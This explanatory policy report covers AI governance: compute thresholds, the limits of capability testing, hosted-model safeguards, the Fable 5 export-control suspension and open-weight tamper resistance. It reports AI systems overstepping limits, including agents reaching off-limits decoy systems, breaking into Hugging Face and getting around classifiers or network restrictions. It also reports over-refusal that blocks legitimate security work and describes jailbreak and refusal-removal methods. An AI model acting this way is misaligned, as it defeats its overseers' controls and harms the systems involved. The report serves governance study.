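Ansari describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, models trained at a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 every year. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

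| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

After three years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 27, so a legislature writing an automatic reduction into law would have little idea how steep to make it. One rough check favours the middle of the range. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from early 2025, Ord wrote that the value of not having to train a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and better chips together. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Chips would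 then account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, which leaves about 2.9 for algorithms.

Falling compute requirements and improving chips compound. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year and chips keep improving as they have, that capability would cost about $1 million three years later. Many more organisations could then afford it, and their training runs would be well below the threshold.

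The largest training runs keep growing, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added rising each year. Regulators should lower a threshold if they want to find every model with a particular dangerous capability, and raise it if they want to focus on the few most advanced models. They might also raise it if society has become better at defending itself against that capability, a change that measures of algorithmic progress don't capture.

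One proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would count the same as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The result depends on which measure of performance is used, so the adjusted number would lose much of the objectivity that made compute attractive.

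### Ord's argument about inference

Algorithmic progress wears a threshold down over years. Inference scaling could get around it at once, with a model that already exists. Ord's early 2025 essay gave a rule of thumb, in which the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference are those above the normal amount:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

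A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute would perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its training compute is far below any threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. This calculation adds 0.7 to the exponent for each tenfold increase in inference compute, which is a rough average. The research Ord relies on found that ten times more inference was worth between 3 and 10 times more pre-training, which puts the example anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

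Gains from using more compute on a task often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so a small model may not improve as much as the example requires. Ord replies that companies are quickly raising these limits. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the smaller o1-mini. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single set of weights keeps improving over that whole range.

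The cost of generating longer answers limits some users but not others. Ord's round figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. An answer 10,000 times longer would take 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number used in training. A company that serves millions of people couldn't afford this for every question, but somebody who needs only a few answers, for instance about a chemical weapon, might well afford it. A threshold is supposed to guard against this kind of user.

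Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold could perform nearly as well as the best models of its day. It is weaker evidence about inference in particular, because R1 also benefited from reinforcement learning and an efficiently trained base model.

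Regulators could try to add inference to the count, but Ord objects that the threshold would then depend on how each person uses a model, whereas a training threshold identifies dangerous models. He also considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training prepares them for long reasoning. That would keep the focus on the model, but the rule would be more complicated and less clear.

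Ord softened his conclusion during 2025. In the early essay, he warned that inference scaling could "break" training thresholds. By October, he thought it complicated them but did not necessarily give regulators a reason to abandon them, because large models benefit from extra inference too and the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of training compute. This is convincing if a threshold is meant to find the most capable models, but much less so if it is meant to find every model above a fixed level of danger, since extra inference can lift smaller models over that level even while larger ones stay ahead.

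### A first filter, and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. They therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold gets regulators' attention and a proper evaluation, which determines the precautions its developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues take the same view.

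Other fields also use simple numbers as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a full risk assessment only if it does. The full assessment is needed because concentration alone does not determine how dangerous a site is.

Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts and, with the same methods, can't reduce it without getting a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise justifies thresholds mainly by how easily they identify possibly dangerous systems in advance. If crossing a threshold only triggers a duty to register, mistakes do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the harm as some companies doing more paperwork than regulators intended, and argues that compute may be the only workable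 proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

Hooker's more basic criticism is that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number, or which risk is supposed to appear there. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, grow with scale but are already present far below either figure. When she wrote in 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold, so the rule covered none of the models people were using. That stopped being true with Grok 4, but governments still have not justified their thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, also warns that thresholds could divert safety work from near-term risks. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in where regulators set thresholds, and Hooker was the head of its research lab.

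The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, because an evaluation can clear them, but much less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody has to evaluate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests a safety buffer, a lower threshold that allows for later improvements. It estimates that current enhancements can improve a model as much as using up to 30 times the training compute would. A regulator worried about what a 10²⁶ FLOP model can do would then set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just low enough to include R1. But a lower threshold covers many more models. Over 200 models already exceeded 10²³ FLOP when the article appeared, compared with two in 2017.

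Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks they care about, and examine the top 5–10%. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of median income, so that it rises with incomes. A moving threshold would not go out of date, and it would give new safety institutes a steady supply of models to learn from. However, regulators would examine some models even in a year when none was dangerous. The index also relies on test results, which don't exist until a model has been trained, so a developer could not know before training whether its model would be examined. The index would therefore work better as a second stage, after a compute count, than as a replacement for one.

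### What testing adds

Testing measures the model itself. In benchmarking, the model answers a fixed set of questions and gets a score. In red-teaming, people try to make it do something harmful. Executive Order 14110 listed the capabilities that most concerned the US government: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A tester can turn each of these into tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw.

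Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, and planned compute is one of the few figures available. During training, the developer can test saved copies of the weights. If the results are worrying, the developer still has time to improve its security, or to stop, before the model is finished. Reassuring results are less informative, because the saved copies have not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length.

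The most informative tests come after training and before release, when the developer can examine the model with the tools it will have once released. Heim and Koessler recommend that testers also fine-tune the model and otherwise enhance it to bring out as much of its capability as they can. They suggest repeating the tests periodically and whenever changes amount to a new family of models, but not after every small update.

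Tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test system even once is able to do so, but a model that fails may be able to as well. The testers may have written poor prompts, left out a useful tool or allowed too little inference. The model may also have refused a task it could have done, in which case the test measured its safeguards rather than its ability.

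Even with perfect prompts, testers can miss rare successes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can recognise a success and tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A run of 100 failures is compatible with a true success rate as high as 3%.

Positive results also have weaknesses. The benchmark's answers may have been in the model's training data, and success on a test task does not establish that the model would cause harm, because harm also depends on attackers' skill and society's defences. But a tester can check a surprising success by trying a fresh version of the task, while no single further test could do the same for a failure.

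Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget users will be able to choose, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This is practical for a hosted model, because the provider sets the limit. Once people can download the weights, users set their own limits, and the developer can only report the budgets it tried. If testers report that they "found no dangerous capability", the result is therefore hard to interpret unless they also report the number of attempts, the tools, the inference budget and whether they had first removed the model's refusals.

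## How a hosted service controls the use of a model

Tests before release can miss a dangerous capability, but a provider that keeps the weights on its own servers still has chances to prevent misuse. It handles every request, so it can refuse a request, record it or stop serving the customer. Suppose a programmer gives part of her company's code to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks it to find and fix the security flaws. This is routine defensive work, but an attacker with a copy of the code could send the same request. To distinguish between them, the provider has to use what it knows about the customer and the customer's other requests.

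### The path of a request

The programmer first needs an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of controls on inference, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify their API customers and can trace requests to an account. A provider can therefore connect a customer's requests and cut that customer off. This identification is less than a full know-your-customer check, and it misses people with false or stolen identities. If the customer is a company with its own app, the provider may not know who typed the question. Stricter checks would catch more impostors, but they take time and require honest users to hand over identity documents.

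The account's access tier determines which models the programmer can use, how many requests she can send and which safeguards apply. In May 2026, Anthropic's first API tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth allowed 4,000. Limits like these slow down automated attacks, but they don't stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. They also sometimes slow down honest customers with a lot of work to do.

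Her request then goes to classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The programmer may well get her answer from Opus 4.8, because searching for vulnerabilities is one of the ambiguous tasks that the classifiers block.

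Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but almost everyone affected could still be innocent. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless. The fallbacks also affect some users more than others. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry, and the blogger thezvi described this range of questions as sometimes comically broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, although its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

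If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still refuse it. Users can sometimes get around its trained refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass safeguards. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports jailbreak tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher rate, if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. Training a model to refuse prohibited requests can also make it refuse honest ones.

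Classifiers also check the model's output. They can catch an innocent-looking question that leads to a dangerous answer, such as when a request to fix a flaw produces working attack code. They are more likely to miss a task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces, and a false alarm can keep an answer from the programmer. Output filters differ a lot between companies. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter its customers can configure, Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm, OpenAI offers a free checking service that developers call separately, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. A law that simply required "output filtering" would therefore mean something different at each company.

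Breaking all of these layers at once is difficult. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers seeking rewards found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one, so it also tries to catch misuse after the model has answered.

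The service keeps a copy of the exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its less restricted twin, for 30 days. Other providers also keep logs, by default for 30 days at OpenAI and 90 days at Google, according to Ansari. Keeping these records reduces confidentiality, especially for companies whose data Anthropic had previously agreed not to store.

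Automated systems search the logs for signs of misuse, and a small group of approved reviewers can read conversations that the systems flag. Anthropic's software records each time they do so in a log they cannot alter. Review can reveal a campaign that was not evident from any single request, but an attacker who spreads the work across several accounts or providers leaves less of a pattern in each. Review also happens only after the user has received the answer.

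The last step is to restrict the account or repair the safeguards. Anthropic can slow an account down, suspend it or close it. However, a banned user may open another account, and a mistaken ban can interrupt an honest company's work. Repairing the safeguards is often more useful. When the provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier and protect every copy of the model it serves, without any action by its customers.

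### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had to make such a repair within days of the launch. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic announced the same day that it was withdrawing both models from all customers. Its other models stayed available.

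The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Providers can already restrict a service by region, but a user's location does not establish their nationality. Blocking users outside the United States would have cut off an American in Paris while letting a French engineer in California, whom the order covered, keep using the model.

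Many requests also don't come from a person who has logged in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that internal tools and automated agents send requests on behalf of whoever uses them. Anthropic might know which company sent a request but not the nationality of the employee behind it. The firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

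The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

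Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can check it because they can use the other models too. If it is correct, the suspension denied attackers very little, because they could have downloaded a model from the open-weight Kimi series with the abilities described in the report. The government may have worried that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the method did not, but the government has not published its own assessment.

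During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a new one. The new classifier also made the service worse for people like the programmer, because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

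Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

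The models' return was conditional. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

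A provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model from the market within hours. But the control was too crude to apply the order's distinction between foreigners and Americans. Anthropic could restore access for approved organisations because it already knew who they were. To do the same for the public, it would have to verify everyone's nationality in advance and require its business customers to verify their staff's. These checks would be a heavy burden on millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

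The case also showed that there is no agreement on when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to marginal risk, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would score low on at least that one. A government would still need its own evidence before relying on a score, because the score will often come from the company whose safeguard failed.

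### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now try to sort users by purpose, which is easier to do in advance than sorting them by nationality at short notice. Anthropic first tried this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and released no version to the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40 organisations. This kept the model from most attackers, but it also prevented everyone else outside the group from using it for ordinary purposes.

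With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic instead offered one model with different safeguards for different users. The public gets the model's general abilities, and approved defenders also get its full cyber abilities. Anthropic planned a similar programme for biologists, who would get biology and chemistry answers but not cyber ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists newer pairs, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, with the same split between general and limited access.

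OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-6 Astra is similar but has more levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already introduced two levels of access for security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

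| Model and tier | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers | No version for the public |
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved Glasswing partners | Same underlying model, without the cyber safeguards |
| Planned biology access | A small number of life scientists | Cyber safeguards stay; biology and chemistry safeguards do not |
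| GPT-6 Astra, standard | General users | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards; fewer refusals only on some other models |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Red | Separately approved organisations | Fewer refusals for authorised security work |

Daybreak Blue members have passed a check but still get Astra's standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse fewer of their requests. Individuals who want Blue access need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and they normally cannot apply for Red. Approved users must also switch Daybreak on for their work, and they may not resell it or build it into a product for outsiders.

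These rules make it harder for an attacker to get access through a careless customer, but they also keep out honest people who work alone. A freelance security researcher may have the same skills and purpose as an employee at an approved company. OpenAI decides partly by judging how well an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, and some had turned to open-weight models instead. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse.

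The tiers also concentrate the risk in fewer accounts. An attacker who steals an approved defender's login gets a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, and the requests may look like the defender's normal work. Security keys reduce this risk, but they don't help if the attacker is an employee.

### Twenty controls and their opponents

Most of these controls are already in commercial use, so a regulator could require them without having to invent them. Ansari's September 2026 review covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor use, seven verify what a system did and seven limit what it can do. Fifteen have a commercial basis in use today, including usage records, account checks, output filters and rate limits. Two more could follow within two or three years, two need substantial research and one is speculative.

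Here, "in use" means that a provider sells or operates the underlying technology, but not that the technology would satisfy a regulator. Reports of capability tests meet this standard, for example, even though an outsider has to trust the developer's account of the tests. No provider offers a stronger version that uses cryptography to prove which model the developer tested and what the result was.

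Ansari then assessed each mechanism against opponents with different roles and resources. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service. None was adequate against a state-level deployer, a government that runs the model itself, though three gave partial protection.

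Almost every control described above depends on the honesty of whoever runs the servers. A deployer that wants to misuse the model can switch off the filters, falsify the logs and approve its own account. There are three partial exceptions. Two use cryptography, one to prove what software ran inside a protected part of the hardware and the other to sign the model's reasoning and tool use. The third is rate limiting. Ansari argues that even a state would have to go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but this seems generous to rate limiting, because a state with its own data centres could do without the platform.

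The evidence behind the ratings is thin. Ansari assigned them all, and a second person checked the readiness of only seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, which the second person rated more cautiously. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement. The unweighted figure was 0.53. Ansari warns against reading much into either figure. The check covered only readiness, so it doesn't support the ratings against opponents. The finding about state-level deployers rests mainly on the argument that a server's owner controls its safeguards, which is strong enough without the scores.

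### Distillation through false accounts

A company can distil a hosted model without a jailbreak, by asking ordinary questions from accounts opened under false names. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude in order to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Its launch post for Fable 5 did not name the companies or give the number of accounts and requests, so readers cannot tell from the post alone how large these campaigns were or how much their organisers gained.

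Quotas are a weak defence against someone collecting a model's answers to train another model. At 50 requests a minute, one account in Anthropic's first tier could collect 1,000 answers in 20 minutes, which has sometimes been enough to train a capable student model. Organisers of bigger campaigns can divide the work among many accounts so that each one resembles a normal customer. To detect them, a provider has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

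When Fable 5's classifiers flag possible distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a model trained on the answers learns from a weaker model. If the flag is wrong, this does less harm than a ban. It could still affect honest customers, because a company that tests a chatbot with thousands of similar questions may look like one that is copying it. Stronger identity checks would make false accounts more expensive but would mean more paperwork for everyone.

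### Use inside the company

Customer accounts and access tiers do little to control the provider's own use of a model. The provider's researchers can run the model before release, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. The National CIO Review reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards in OpenAI tests, tried in 56% of cases to reach decoy systems that were off limits. Astra stayed within its assigned task.

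OpenAI learned how serious this gap could be in July 2026, when its agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Afterwards, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely restart. The pause shows that a company can stop its own use of a model as well as its customers' use, but OpenAI did so only after another company's systems had been breached.

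Anthropic monitors some of its internal use of its models and reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to use a service illegitimately. Anthropic judges that the model did this to finish a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A rate just below 0.01% could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, and the figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

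Outsiders have few ways to check such reports. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act applies, with only narrow exceptions, to systems used inside a company, but that nobody has worked out in detail what its duties mean for internal inference. A rule that covers only the service offered to the public would miss the period when a new model is least understood and has the fewest safeguards.

### Privacy and central control

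The logs that help a provider find attackers also contain its customers' code, business plans and private questions. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it legally harder to justify than monitoring training runs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the government may now be able to see what providers monitor for safety. That concern became more concrete when Anthropic agreed, under the terms of Fable 5's return, to report malicious activity to the US government. Reporting an attack is reasonable, but customers will want to know who decides what counts as one and how much of a conversation the government receives.

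To reduce the conflict, Anthropic is introducing a system that lets companies keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, some eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention, though the classifiers still check their requests as they arrive. But if Anthropic is right that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, each exemption makes those attacks harder to detect.

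One objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in a few companies, and a new example emerged the day after Fable 5's launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and withdrew the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". When a model visibly refuses a request, users at least know to look for help elsewhere. When the limit is hidden, they may blame their own work or publish results that the provider has made worse. Any safety reason seems unlikely to justify hiding limits from ordinary customers, who rely on the provider to tell them what they are paying for.

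Governments can restrain these companies, but whoever controls the provider also gains power over its users abroad. Ansari cites research suggesting that many countries have little influence over how companies train frontier models and can mostly govern only their use. The Fable 5 order showed that even their influence over use is limited when the US government has authority over the servers. Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. Foreign hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on a hosted model could lose access overnight because of an order they had no part in and cannot appeal.

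Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. It has a commercial interest in limiting that power, but the request is sound. In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can publish their reasons. A law could allow a short suspension without published reasons, then require officials to disclose the evidence to the provider, let an independent body review it, and end the suspension if the evidence does not support it.

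## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide within hours because its customers never had a copy of the model. Once a developer publishes weights, everyone who downloads them has a copy, and most of a hosted service's controls stop working. The table shows what happens to each safeguard when people run the model on their own hardware.

| Safeguard | After download | Reason |
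|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access tiers | End | The developer can vet the first recipients, but they can pass the file on |
| Rate limits | End | Speed depends only on the user's hardware |
| Filters on requests and answers | End, unless the user keeps them | The developer can publish a filter with the model, but the user can leave it out |
| Logs and review | End | The exchanges never reach the developer |
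| Account bans | End | The user needs no account |
| Labels on AI-generated output | Mostly end | Users can switch off labelling software and often remove marks built into the weights |
| Repairs | Become optional | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it |
| Recall | Ends | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusal | Travels with the weights | Further training can remove it |
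| Missing knowledge | Travels with the weights | The user has to teach the model what it lacks or supply the information with the question |

A company that serves a downloaded model to its own customers can restore filters and logging, but the model's developer has little power to make it do so.

The loss of monitoring matters most when someone is preparing to do serious harm. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about such use. But the absence of outside control also helps some honest users. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents,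 safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

### Trained refusal

A model's refusals are learned behavior stored in its weights, which fine-tuning changes. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a little further training can remove refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

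Honest users can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can do this. A clinic that adapts a model to its own records may therefore end up with weaker safeguards than the developer tested. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

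Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. In one design, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until those attacks no longer work. A related group of methods, called unlearning, are meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model.

The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the models, the best methods withstood only around several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason for the difference is that each inventor trains the model against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one.

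Inconsistent testing makes claims of tamper resistance harder to judge. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that every group uses its own attacks, assumptions and measures, and it offers a common test, with results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence. Until the evidence improves, a claim that a safeguard resists tampering deserves little weight unless someone other than its inventor has tried to break the safeguard.

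### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model after it has learned dangerous material usually hides that knowledge without removing it, which is why it comes back so quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of never teaching the model that material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the data, and others got a version without documents on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

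The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. Over 91% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. In the main stage of pre-training, the researchers dropped the rest, including many harmless documents. For the final stage, they also tried a less strict version, using a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keeping those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

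The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and no better than guessing in one of the two question formats. Their general abilities did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

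*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even ten thousand steps of fine-tuning costs less than $100, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting the text to be harder than the training. The dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, although it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. How well filtering protects a model therefore depends mainly on how hard the removed material is to find.

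Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering in a case where the material to remove is easy to find. They trained protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of from words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 3 billion weights.

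But most of the missing sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, or $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering may be a bigger obstacle in much larger ones. Even if the cost were a thousand times higher, it would be only about $80,000, which a well-funded group could pay. The performance scores measure how well a model predicts protein data, not whether anyone could do harm with it. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are uncertain.

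Mild filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Half the data probably still gives a model plenty of chances to learn the same facts.

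Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract along with each question, and the models answered well. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. They point out that somebody who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. This is less reassuring for a more capable model, which could explain and combine papers that its user would not understand.

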